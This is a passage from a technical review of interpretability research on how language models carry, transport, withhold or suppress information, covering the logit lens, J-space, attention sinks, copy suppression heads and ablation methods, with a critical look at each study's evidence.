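Here *q* is position *p* or a later one, and the other symbols mean the same as in the logit lens. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula gives the logit lens.

The average derivative reflects which words the vector tends to make the model produce, now or later, across ordinary text, while the derivative on a single prompt would reflect how the model uses the vector there. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens ranks "spider" highly in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

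Each token has its own direction in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the vectors formed by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually at most 25. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic model they studied most, the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. They claim that it works like the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a small shared store that many processes can read. In their view, the model relies on the J-space to report information or use it flexibly, but not for practised tasks such as writing grammatical text.

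One of their experiments shows why being able to decode a fact is weak evidence that the model uses it. The model silently chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers split their representation of each item into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, then swapped one part at a time with that of another item, using changes of equal size. Swapping the inside part brought the new item into the model's top five outputs on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part, even though the inside part contained 6% to 7% of the representation's variance. A probe can use the whole representation, including the large outside part, which has almost no influence on what the model reports.

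Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a popular summary of the work, makes the shared store look more reliable than the data do. In its example, replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space changes the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. In the paper's larger test, which covered 16 kinds of question, such swaps produced the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap.

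### Present in the lens, absent from the answer

To test selectivity, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages. Over the question's tokens, the researchers swapped the direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language.

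When "Spanish" was swapped for "French", the model named French as the passage's language, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all four tasks, so it was present in the last two but had almost no effect on them. This is what one would expect if a fact can be present without the model reading it out.

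However, the model did use the passage's language. It can't continue a Spanish passage in Spanish without that information, so it must have taken it from another representation.

A test with line widths gave a different result. The model saw passages with lines of roughly equal length and was asked to continue the text, state the number of characters in a line, or give the first letter of that number. When it continued the text, it broke lines at about the right column, but almost no numbers appeared in the lens. Changing every count in the forties to the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the model had to give the number or its first letter, the count appeared in the lens, and the same change moved one answer from 46 to 65 and another from "F" to "S". So the task can determine whether information appears in the lens at all.

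The researchers also told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the direction for "lightning", a concept the prompt didn't contain, at the positions of the user's message. The model didn't produce the word "lightning" until its answer reached the point of naming the thought. Later positions could attend to the inserted content throughout, but it affected the output only when the model had to report it.

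How the model copies information between positions seems to explain part of this. Gurnee and colleagues used the model's weights to identify the 1% of attention heads that best preserve J-space content when copying it. Disabling those heads reduced the rate at which the model reported inserted concepts from 54% to 9%, while disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers didn't reduce it.

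These results may not carry over to facts that a prompt states outright. When the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, the model became almost unable to answer questions that required an unstated intermediate step. Its ability to extract answers from a passage, which is what Ana's questions require, barely changed. However, the researchers did not remove directions for any word among the model's ten most likely outputs, so they may have left the answers in place. Even so, the J-space may matter more when a model infers an answer than when it copies one.

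Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the lens to models that take images as well as text. The lens could read objects and colours in the part of the network that processes the image, before the network combines the image with the question. Just before the answer, which of them it could read depended on the question. In a model they trained themselves, concepts became readable early in training, but the model did not reliably select the concept the question needed until later.

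### Five questions over one passage

Gurnee and colleagues leave open what brings a representation into the J-space. One possibility is a gate at the answer position, where the information is already present and a component determines whether later layers can read it. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) tests this with JGateBench, a matched-prefix benchmark. Each prompt starts with a table that assigns letters to four languages, then gives a three-sentence passage in one of them. Only the instruction after the passage changes.

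| Condition | Instruction | Does the answer depend on the passage's language? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Continue the passage | Yes, but the model needn't name it |
| Report | What language is the passage written in? | Yes |
| Flexible | What symbol corresponds to the language of the passage? | Yes, and the model must look it up in the table |
| Control | Does the passage contain a question mark? | No |
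| Supplied | Treat the language as Swedish. Which symbol is it? | No, because the instruction names a language |

The table appears in every condition to avoid a bias. If it were printed only where the question needs it, the lens would rank the language's name higher there partly because the model had just read it. Mazaheri measured this bias by deliberately printing the table only where it was needed. In the main model, Qwen3.6-27B, the difference in lens rank between the two conditions grew by 26%, from 0.0891 to 0.1126. The error is hard to notice because it makes the expected effect larger.

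The 0.0891 is a difference in percentile rank, averaged over the middle and later layers. The correct language ranked about nine percentage points higher in the vocabulary when the question needed it. The model was right on 94% of prompts in both conditions, so a difference in accuracy can't explain the gap. The model has to look up a symbol in the table in both the flexible and supplied conditions, so comparing them also controls for the use of the table. The correct language still ranked about five points higher when the model had to infer it, and the difference was positive in all four models that Mazaheri tested this way.

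A linear probe could still decode the language at the query position, even when the question was about punctuation. Mazaheri trained one probe on four of the conditions, leaving out the supplied condition, and tested it on new passages. It picked the correct language out of 20 on 57.5% of control prompts and 80.8% of report prompts. These accuracies are 6.4 to 9.0 times the 9.0% reached by a probe trained on shuffled labels.

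That floor is too low for this benchmark. The correct language is always one of the four in the table, so a probe that decoded only the table's contents could be right 25% of the time. The control result is still more than twice that, which is strong evidence that information about the passage's language had reached the end of the prompt.

The form of the language information differed somewhat between conditions. A probe trained only on control prompts identified the language on 16.3% of report prompts. Subtracting each condition's average activation raised this to 61.3%, although Mazaheri added this correction after seeing the first result. The question seems to shift the activations as a whole while leaving much of the language information in a similar form.

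### How much attention carries

To measure transport, Mazaheri used activation patching between prompts with passages in different languages. Mazaheri replaced one component's output at the end of the prompt with its output from the other run, then read the lens three to five layers later. The score is the base-10 logarithm of one plus the number of words that rank above the other run's language. A reported increase of 1 means that the number inside the logarithm became ten times smaller.

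Patching the attention output at layer 39 of 64 gave +1.610 in the flexible condition (a roughly 41-fold reduction in the count) and +0.098 in the control condition (a roughly 1.25-fold reduction). Both conditions used the same passage and table, so the difference comes from the question. Attention at this layer brought in much more information about the language when answering the question required it.

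Some transport took place even without demand. Around layer 36, at the lower edge of the transport window, attention carried similar amounts in both conditions, but at layer 39 the difference became large. Patching the residual stream at layer 39 had 30.3 times the effect of patching any component below the window in the flexible condition, and 4.2 times in the control condition. This is evidence against a gate that only reveals what is already at the query position, because the usable content was not there in comparable strength at earlier layers.

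The size of the peak depends heavily on the measure. Percentile rank hardly distinguishes a word in first place from one in 25th, since both outrank nearly all of the 248,320 words in the vocabulary. By percentile rank, layer 39 had only 1.1 to 2.7 times the effect of the strongest component below the window, and every confidence interval included 1. The logarithmic score preserves differences near the top, where the transported language ends up.

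Layer 39 also opposes the transport through its feed-forward output. Patching in that output moved the other run's language down the ranking, with a score of −0.400. This happened in the flexible condition, when the model needed the language, so the opposition doesn't explain why a model leaves a fact unused.

The remaining prediction is that unneeded information that reaches the end of the prompt has little effect on the answer. The closest test replaced the residual stream at the end of the prompt, after layer 39, with its average over other prompts in the same condition. This removes information about the language, along with everything else specific to the prompt. On 50 prompts per condition, accuracy fell from 98% to 38% when the model had to name the language, fell by 12 percentage points when it had to look up the symbol, and rose by 8 points on the punctuation question.

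The model evidently didn't need the language information at those positions to answer about punctuation. But the average also removed any information there about question marks, and accuracy still didn't drop. The answer to the control question must come from somewhere else, so this is weak evidence about how later layers treat the language in particular. Swapping only the language and measuring the logits of "yes" and "no" would test the prediction directly.

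### When the lens moves and the answer does not

Mazaheri also tested whether a change in the lens predicts a change in the answer. Each prompt had its own randomly assigned table, so it was possible to predict one specific wrong answer. If a patch brings in Finnish and the model uses it, the model should give the letter assigned to Finnish by the table in the patched prompt. Copying the answer from the run that supplied the patch would usually give a different letter.

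On the same 80 pairs of prompts, Mazaheri patched the whole residual stream at layer 39, the attention output at that layer, and the output of a single head within it. All three patches raised the new language's score in the lens by similar amounts, between 1.63 and 1.83. But patching the residual stream raised the predicted letter's lead over the other wrong letters by 2.56 logits, while the two attention patches raised it by only 0.44 and 0.35. Patching the stream made the model choose the predicted letter on 29 of the 80 pairs, compared with one pair for the attention output and none for the single head.

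In a separate run with 60 pairs, patching all 14 attention and feed-forward outputs at seven consecutive layers also did not reproduce the effect of patching the residual stream. The model chose the predicted letter only 2.5 percentage points more often than the average other wrong letter, compared with 42.5 points when the stream was patched. The patched outputs may conflict with the rest of the run, so this result doesn't rule out that they contribute to the answer. Still, even a large amount of transport, as measured by the lens, wasn't enough to change the answer.

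This warning also applies to the main transport result. +1.610 and +0.098 are changes in the lens, so the roughly 16-fold difference between them is not a 16-fold difference in influence on the answer.

Unlike Ana's prompt, the benchmark requires the model to infer the language, because no token states it. The evidence for the language is spread across the passage, and patching the passage's last 12 tokens carried almost nothing to the answer position. Mazaheri therefore found where the language information arrives but did not identify its source. In Ana's prompt, an attention head could copy "nurse" from a single position, which may be easier and may involve other layers.

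Most of the detailed results also come from Qwen3.6-27B, an unusual model in which only every fourth layer has standard attention. In gemma-4-31B, patches began to change the answer at about 60% of the network's depth, close to the 56% to 66% found in Qwen, but Mazaheri didn't use the lens to measure transport in gemma. In a second Qwen task, tracking objects as they change places, the transport was split between layers 39 and 48.

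The experiments also do not rule out a gate on the transport itself. Attention from the end of the prompt to the passage changed with the question more at layer 39 than at three comparison layers. The change was 1.90 times as large for the median head, but only 1.16 times as large for the most sensitive heads. A component that responds to the question could be directing the layer 39 heads towards the passage or away from it, which would be withholding.

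### Information that waits at its own position

A fact can be fully available in one place in a model but have no control over the answer from another place. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) compared the two places in four models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters. It used short prompts such as "The capital of France is", where "France" is the entity and "capital of" is the relation. The prompts also covered tasks such as past tenses, plurals and chemical symbols.

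One experiment used pairs of prompts that asked for the same relation but about different entities, such as the capitals of France and Japan. Replacing the vector at "France" with the one at "Japan" made the model answer "Tokyo". In early and middle layers, such patches worked 90% to 100% of the time, while patches at the last token of the prompt worked about 2.4% of the time. In late layers, patches at the last token worked 88% to 97% of the time and those at the entity only 2% to 4%, presumably because later positions had already read the entity's vector.

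Information about the relation began to determine the answer through the last token at an earlier layer. To measure this, Agarwal patched in the last token from a prompt with the same entity and a different relation, such as the language of France, and checked whether the model answered "French". The table gives the first layer at which each kind of patch worked more than 40% of the time for two tested layers in a row.

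| Model | Layers in the model | Relation takes control | Entity takes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The order was the same at every threshold from 20% to 50%, and it agrees with the attention-blocking experiments of Geva and colleagues. Attention heads could therefore use the question to select what they read. In Ana's prompt, they could read her city and leave her job unread at its own position, without any component suppressing it.

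Agarwal describes the delay as "delayed routing, not delayed knowledge". The patches support the claim that knowledge isn't delayed better than the claim that routing is, because an early patch at the last token may fail if later layers read "France" again and replace the patched content. Mazaheri observed something similar when patching in a different language. The language patched in at layer 33 had disappeared by layers 46 to 51, while a patch at layer 36 kept about half its effect and patches from layer 39 onwards kept nearly all of it. Mazaheri suspects that the model recovers the original language from the passage, but didn't confirm it.

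A late patch may transfer a finished answer, because by then the last token may already encode "Tokyo" and not just "Japan". The layer at which the entity starts to determine the output could therefore be where the model computes the answer, some time after the entity arrives. Every question in the study also needed its entity, so the study is evidence about when a model reads information, not about whether it leaves unneeded information unread.

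### Attention that goes to the first token

An attention head's weights must sum to one even when nothing in the prompt is relevant to it. Many heads then attend to the first token, which is called an attention sink. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) explains how this can leave information unread and how a signal elsewhere in the prompt can cause the head to read it.

Three open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters received lists of sentences with arbitrary labels and had to label a new sentence at the end. For example, complaints might be labeled "bar" and compliments "foo". Attention heads in the middle layers write each sentence's type into the position of its label. About ninety later heads, the readers, then compare the new sentence's type with the stored types and copy the labels that match.

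Suppose *N* labels precede the new sentence, and *n* of them match it. If a reader gives each matching label a raw score of *L*, each other label a score of 0 and the first token a score of *s*, the share of its attention that goes to the matching labels is

$$m = \frac{n e^L}{n e^L + (N - n) + r + e^s}$$

where *r* is the contribution of all other positions. Take four labels, two of them matching, with *L* = 2, *r* = 1 and *s* = 5. These numbers are invented, and they give the matching labels 9% of the head's attention. Lowering *s* by 3.25 raises their share to 63%, although their own scores haven't changed.

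In the models, the score of the first token falls when any label is repeated. Heads in the early layers detect the repetition, and later heads carry this information to the end of the prompt. Gao and Gao found a direction there that separates prompts with repeated labels from matched prompts without repeats. Adding this direction to the prompts without repeats, at the strength the model itself uses, lowered the first token's score relative to the matching labels by 1.75 to 3.65 in three readers of Qwen3-4B. Random directions of the same size changed the relative score by at most 0.2.

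The most selective of these readers gave the first token 91% of its attention when no label repeated and 21% when labels did. When Gao and Gao disabled 16 of the heads that detect repetition, the reader's attention to the first token rose from 21% to 40%, so those heads account for only part of the switch. The researchers don't know where the rest of the signal comes from.

Parking attention in this way counts as withholding, because another position outscores the labels. The S-Inhibition Heads in the sentences about Mary and John reduce a read that would otherwise happen, whereas here the labels go unread unless a signal switches the read on. Removing that signal makes the readers attend less to the labels, so an experiment that only removes components and checks whether a fact's influence increases would miss the switch. Adding the signal is more informative, because it shows that the labels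 were readable and that the readers were attending elsewhere.

Attending to the first token diverts attention from the labels, but it also affects the output somewhat, because that token isn't completely inert. The added direction did slightly more than open the switch, since it also raised matching labels slightly relative to the others. The switch is also stronger in some models than in others. When no label repeated, Qwen still gave one of the labels on 10% of prompts, while Llama-3.2-3B did so on 67%.

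The comparison with Ana's prompt is also limited because this switch responds to repetition anywhere in the prompt, not to which label the new sentence needs. Choosing among the labels is a separate step that depends on matching. Heads that could fetch Ana's job might attend to the first token when the question is about her city, but this study doesn't test that. The circuit it describes also contains about two dozen heads that write against the most recent label, so a model can leave some information unread and cancel other information within the same task.

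## Testing for a component that cancels the fact

If some component cancels the information about Ana's job, replacing that component's output with its average should let her job influence the answer. But the replacement could also raise the score of "nurse" for reasons unrelated to her job. To tell these apart, researchers can make the same replacement on a prompt that doesn't mention a job. This gives four measurements, with the job mentioned or not and the suspected component intact or replaced.

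The prompts for Ana already supply both texts. The fact is present in "Ana works as a nurse" and absent in "Ana waited for a while", and both prompts end with the city question. Each measurement is the lead of "nurse" over a control token that neither text contains, such as "pilot":

$$M = \text{logit}(\text{nurse}) - \text{logit}(\text{pilot})$$

The result of the test is the interaction, which is the effect of the replacement when the fact is present minus its effect when the fact is absent:

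$$I = (M_{\text{present, replaced}} - M_{\text{present, intact}}) - (M_{\text{absent, replaced}} - M_{\text{absent, intact}})$$

The numbers in this table are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

| Case | Present, intact | Present, replaced | Absent, intact | Absent, replaced | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression of the fact | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| No readout | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
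| General lowering of "nurse" | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0 |

In the suppression case, replacing the component raises the lead of "nurse" by 1.5 logits when the text states Ana's job and by only 0.1 when it doesn't. Stating her job adds 0.1 logits to the lead while the component is intact and 1.5 once it is replaced, so the component was reducing the fact's effect by 1.4 logits.

When there is no readout, her job adds 0.1 to the lead whether or not the component is replaced. Replacing the component raises the lead slightly, but by the same amount in both texts.

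General lowering is easy to mistake for suppression. When the text includes her job, removing the component raises the lead from 0.1 to 1.6, exactly as in the suppression case, so a researcher who tested only that prompt would report a suppressor. But removing it also raises the lead by 1.5 when the text doesn't mention a job. This component lowers "nurse" regardless of the text, and removing it doesn't increase the influence of her job.

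### Choosing the control token and the replacement

The choice of control token determines what kind of suppression the test can detect. If a component responds to any mention of a job by lowering all job words equally, "nurse" and "pilot" drop by the same amount and the interaction is zero. Repeating the test with a control word that isn't a job, such as "table", would reveal this suppression.

The choice of sentences to average over also matters. In their study of GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over their ordinary sentences would have preserved whatever those sentences had in common, including the signal that one name occurs twice.

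The same problem would arise with Ana. If every prompt in the average includes a job, the average still encodes that the text mentions one. If a quarter of those prompts contain "nurse", the average also keeps about a quarter of whatever the component writes specifically against "nurse". Averaging over prompts that don't mention a job avoids both problems.

A positive interaction could come from a head that cancels the fact or from one that withholds it by steering other heads' attention away from "nurse". Path patching can distinguish the two because it replaces a head's output only along chosen routes. Researchers can keep the other attention heads as they were and change only what reaches the logits without passing through them. If the interaction persists, the head's own output counteracts "nurse".

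### Copy suppression

The idea that a head can lower the scores of words in its own context comes from GPT-2 small's two Negative Name Movers, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11. To test this in general, Wang and colleagues passed representations of many names through each head's $W_{OV}$ matrix and then through the output directions. In 98% of cases, the name was among the five words whose scores the head would lower most, compared with 12% for an average head.

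McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied what the layer 10 head does on ordinary web text. They describe its main role in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that already occurs in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. The head detects this prediction at the current position and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It writes against "love", which lowers that word's logit and makes "war" more likely.

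The head's weights support this account. In an idealised setting where each position holds information about only one token, for 84.7% of GPT-2's vocabulary, a token the head attends to is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, when the model predicts a token, the head attends to that token more than to any other.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour these steps explain, the researchers kept only its tendency to attend to predicted words and write against them, and replaced the rest of its output with averages. They compared this with replacing the head's entire direct output:

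$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{replaced}}}$$

Each *D* is an average KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities move from their original values. Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the effect. McDougall and colleagues do not claim to predict when the head will act or how strongly.

The model's prediction triggers this head, whether or not the question needs the predicted word. When asked about the city, the model predicts "Lisbon", so the head should attend to "Lisbon" and lower its score, even though it is the correct answer. The head should lower the score of "nurse" only if earlier components have started to predict "nurse".

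This can happen to words that the continuation doesn't need. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", the head makes another "Adobe" less likely, which makes the correct continuation, "passwords", more likely. If other heads copied Ana's job when it wasn't needed and this head then made it less likely, the test would show a positive interaction. Copy suppression is therefore one way a model could cancel an unused fact, but the fact would first have to gain some support as an answer.

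### Do these heads single out false statements?

Other researchers proposed a more selective role for the same two heads. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) re-examined this proposal with prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". GPT-2 can either copy "Indonesian" or give the answer it learned in training. It gave the true answer on 412 of 10,000 prompts. Multiplying the two heads' attention to the false word by 10 raised that number to 5,274. Moderate changes to other heads had little effect.

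This could come from heads that recognise and suppress falsehoods, or from heads that suppress any word the model is about to copy. Campregher and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by replacing the false statement with a true one. If the heads acted only on falsehoods, strengthening them should now make little difference. But multiplying the heads' attention by 5 reduced GPT-2's accuracy to below 90%, and multiplying it by 10 reduced it to below 70%. The heads also suppressed true statements that the model was supposed to repeat.

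Some of the extra correct answers in the first experiment were copied from the prompt rather than recalled from the weights. In 62% of GPT-2's prompts, the subject's name contained the true answer. With the heads' attention multiplied by 10, the model was right on 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. Making the model less likely to copy one word often just led it to copy another.

Tenfold attention is far outside the heads' normal range, so these experiments show what kind of effect the heads have, but not how large it is in an ordinary run. But the result with true statements is hard to explain if the heads detect whether a statement is false.

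### Suppression that develops after copying

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied the order in which copying and suppression appear during training. They gave the sentences about Mary and John to Pythia models saved at points throughout training. Early on, the models usually ranked the repeated name above the correct one. After 2,000 steps, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the correct name higher only 31.7% of the time, although its predictions of ordinary text were still improving.

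To find the heads responsible, the researchers replaced each head in turn on one set of prompts, ranked the promising ones on a second set, and fixed the selection before measuring its effect on new prompts. This avoids the selection bias that also arises from reporting a probe's best layer. If none of the smallest model's 144 heads had any effect, the largest of 144 independent estimates would still average about 2.6 standard errors above zero. A search for heads that suppress "nurse" could mistake noise for an effect in the same way.

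For the final measurement, they replaced each selected head's output at the last token with its average over sentences in which no name was repeated. They used an average because the output from a single sentence could have brought in a competing name. The sentences used for the averages shared no names or templates with the evaluation sentences.

The replacement raised the correct name's lead over the repeated one by 0.80 logits in the 160-million-parameter model, 0.29 in the 410-million-parameter model and 0.38 in the 1-billion-parameter model. In another experiment, changing the name that the heads read at its first mention moved their support to the new name. The heads were therefore copying the name they read.

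Dahiya and Blondin then identified the head that does most to favour the correct name at the end of training and traced it back through training. The table shows its development in the 160-million-parameter model.

| Stage of training | Attention to the second mention of the repeated name | Direct contribution to that name's score |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000, when accuracy is lowest | 0.9% | −0.03 |
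| Step 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.34 |
| End of training | 93.4% | −6.22 |

They also copied the head's final parameters into the step-2,000 checkpoint, leaving everything else unchanged. The correct name's lead rose from −0.75 to +0.85, which is 35% of the way to its value at the end of training. The figure was 68% in the 410-million-parameter model and 41% in the 1-billion-parameter model. So the changes to this head during training are enough to produce much of the recovery, but other components contribute too.

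This is good evidence of suppression, but not yet of suppression of an unused fact. The repeated name is a plausible answer to the same question, whereas "nurse" is not a plausible city. The two-by-two design would also require replacing the suppressing head in sentences without a repeated name, to check that the replacement has less effect there. Copying develops before suppression, which suggests that suppression may become useful only once copying has created something to suppress. Dahiya and Blondin raise this possibility but say that their experiments don't explain why copying develops first.

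### Writers and cancellers

Large opposing contributions can also add up to almost nothing. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied heads that carry information about a task shown by examples. Each prompt contained four pairs of digits labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as whether the two digits sum to more than 7, and a fifth pair for the model to label. The study covered two families of rules in three Pythia models.

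Wang classified a head as a "writer" if it supported the correct label and as a "canceller" if it opposed it, based on interventions on pairs of prompts with the same final digits but different rules. Wang then removed each group of heads on 500 new prompts by setting their outputs to zero. The effects below are changes in the difference between the correct label's logit and the other label's logit.

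| Rules and model | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Accuracy before and after removing cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% → 61.4% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% → 60.0% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% → 65.4% |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% → 59.0% |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% → 58.2% |
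| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% → 59.8% |

In the first row, removing both groups has no net effect, although each group matters on its own. A researcher who tested only the combined set would conclude that these heads do nothing.

The cancellers' output also depends on the content they attend to. For the strongest canceller in each setting, Wang kept the attention weights but shuffled the content they applied to, which removed 52% to 83% of the head's negative contribution. A head that lowered the same label on every prompt would not show this drop.

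Calling these heads "cancellers" may still be an overstatement. Wang measures the correct label's lead over the only alternative, and a head can reduce that lead by promoting the wrong label without suppressing the correct one. Some of these heads could be copying the wrong label from the examples. Comparing each label with an unrelated token, such as "C", would help show whether a head promotes the wrong label or suppresses the correct one. The models also performed only slightly better than guessing, so these heads may reflect how poorly the models had learned the task.

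A head's role can also change with the task. The cancellers from the first row supported correct answers when the 410-million-parameter model had to name antonyms, and removing them lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.56. In Ana's case, a suppressor found with one kind of question may therefore do something different with another, so researchers have to test it with the question they want to explain. Wang's cancellers also oppose the answer the model needs, so they don't show that a model cancels information because it is irrelevant.

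### A correct count that loses out late

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) examines a task in which models appear to work out an answer but fail to give it. The prompts ask how many times a letter occurs in a word, as in "The number of p's in apple is". The correct count was always 1, 2 or 3, and models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families did about as well as guessing. Yet linear probes at the end of the word decoded the correct count with more than 80% accuracy in most layers. The probes were less accurate at the answer position, so some information was lost on the way there.

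On prompts that a model answered wrongly, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to track the probability of its answer minus the probability of the correct count through its layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last attention layer widened this gap by about 9 percentage points and the last feed-forward layer by about 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last feed-forward layer widened it by about 7.5 points. They conclude that these components suppress the correct answer.

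But the gap also grows when a component promotes the wrong answer. Suppose that "1" and "2" are the only possible answers and have equal logits, and that "2" is correct. If a layer adds 1 to the logit of "1", the gap goes from 0 to 46 points, although nothing has lowered the logit of "2". This is a real possibility for Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answers "1". Choosing prompts that the model answers wrongly also guarantees a gap at the final layer, so the gap must appear at some layer.

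The researchers also tested influence more directly with activation patching. They copied activations from a prompt where the model favoured the correct answer into one with a different word or letter. Most of the useful activations moved the result towards the correct count, but those from one head in Qwen's last attention layer moved it 10% to 15% of the way in the other direction.

This supports the claim that a late component can work against a correct count, but less strongly than the lens results might suggest. The effect is small and involves one attention head, whereas the lens results also point to feed-forward layers. The score again compares the correct count with its competitors, so promoting a wrong count would look the same as suppressing the right one. The head might also be lowering whatever the model currently predicts, as copy suppression heads do.

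There is therefore fairly good evidence that the correct count is available and loses its advantage late, but it doesn't settle whether other contributions cancel or outweigh it. To find out, researchers could replace the last feed-forward layer's output with its average and measure the correct count against an unrelated number, such as "7". Doing this for words with different counts would complete the two-by-two design.

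### Why a negative contribution is not enough

Direct logit attribution is a common way to search for suppressors. For Ana's job, it gives each component's direct contribution to the lead of "nurse" over "pilot":

$$d_c = o_c \cdot (u_{\text{nurse}} - u_{\text{pilot}})$$

A negative $d_c$ shows that the component's output points against "nurse". The calculation doesn't remove or change the component, so $d_c$ doesn't show what would happen without it. Later components might respond to its absence. The component might also make the same contribution when the text doesn't mention a job, as with general lowering.

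Negative contributions are also extremely common. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) examines them for tokens that a model considered but didn't choose. It compares each token's contributions with those of a random token from the model's top fifty, those of a random word from the vocabulary, and the same contributions with their signs shuffled.

The ratio of negative to positive contributions for the losing token was within 0.02 of the ratio for the top-fifty token in every model. The negative contributions were also as widely spread as those with shuffled signs. Removing the eight most negative components raised the losing token's logit about as much as the same procedure raised the competitor's.

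Most words would have a similarly long list of components with negative contributions, so such a list for "nurse" isn't evidence that the model is suppressing her job. Direct logit attribution is more useful for choosing candidate components. Wang used it this way, then assigned roles and measured effects by intervention.

### How other components respond to a removal

Removing a suppressor can have little effect because another component takes over its role. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer, another layer compensated. In GPT-2 small, Backup Name Movers start copying the correct name when researchers remove the usual Name Movers.

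Copy suppression produces some of this compensation. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three Name Movers, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. They suppressed "Mary" less because it was being copied less. The backup heads instead compensated by attending more to the name and raising its logit, since they normally attend to it less when the Name Movers copy it.

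The two negative heads can also make up for each other. If the head in layer 10 doesn't lower a predicted word, the word is still strongly predicted in layer 11, where the other head can suppress it more. McDougall and colleagues found that this connection accounted for up to half of the layer 10 head's indirect effect on the model's loss. If two such heads cancelled Ana's job, replacing either one might barely change the score of "nurse", so researchers also need to replace both together.

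The model's final rescaling step can also compensate. It divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so removing a large contribution can increase the effect of the remaining ones. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, examined one head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M. On the 2% of tokens where the head had the greatest direct effect, the rescaling amplified the remaining logits 98.75% of the time when the head was replaced with its average. Such amplification should hardly affect the lead of "nurse" over "pilot" when that lead is close to zero, but it could change a large lead enough to distort the interaction.

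Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of what looks like compensation is opposition that was already present. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed only in the stated attribute. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict.

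Instead of removing these neurons, they set their activations to different points between the values for the two statements. On their scale, λ = 1 is the normal value, λ = −1 is the value from the other statement, and λ = 0 is the midpoint. For another component *r*, they measured how much it supported the correct verdict at each point and fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

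A component that switches on only after damage would do nothing at first and then respond abruptly, whereas one that already opposes the neurons would weaken its opposition gradually as their signal weakens, giving a straight line with a negative slope. Of the 81 testable components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the results at two settings in between fairly well, with $R^2$ values of 0.65 to 0.91 across the models.

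Ahmad and colleagues therefore favour a single explanation for compensation. That goes further than their evidence, which covers one task and a smaller test on the Mary and John sentences. They also chose the components for outputs that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. For those components, however, the gradual response is good evidence that the opposition existed before the intervention.

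Their scale also exposes a problem with replacing a component by its average. If a neuron's two values in a pair have midpoint *m* and differ by Δ, setting it to *v* gives

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neuron's normal value is 0.9, its value for the other statement is 1.1, and its average over all prompts is 1.3. Then λ = −3, so the average, which was meant to be neutral, is well past the other statement's value. An average can be neutral over a whole set of prompts but have large and varied effects on individual ones.

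Researchers can check their result for Ana by replacing the component's output with its output from the matching prompt that doesn't state her job. The matching prompt needs no change, because the component already produces this output there. If a component lowers "nurse" equally in both prompts, the replacement doesn't change its effect, so this test also distinguishes general lowering from suppression of the fact.

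### Cancelling for reasons other than relevance

Even a clear positive interaction wouldn't show that a component cancels Ana's job specifically because the question doesn't need it. The component might be correcting overconfidence, meaning that the model's predictions are right less often than its probabilities imply. Removing the direct effect of GPT-2's layer 10 negative head changed the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. McGrath and colleagues found that late feed-forward layers also lower the score of the token the model rates most likely.

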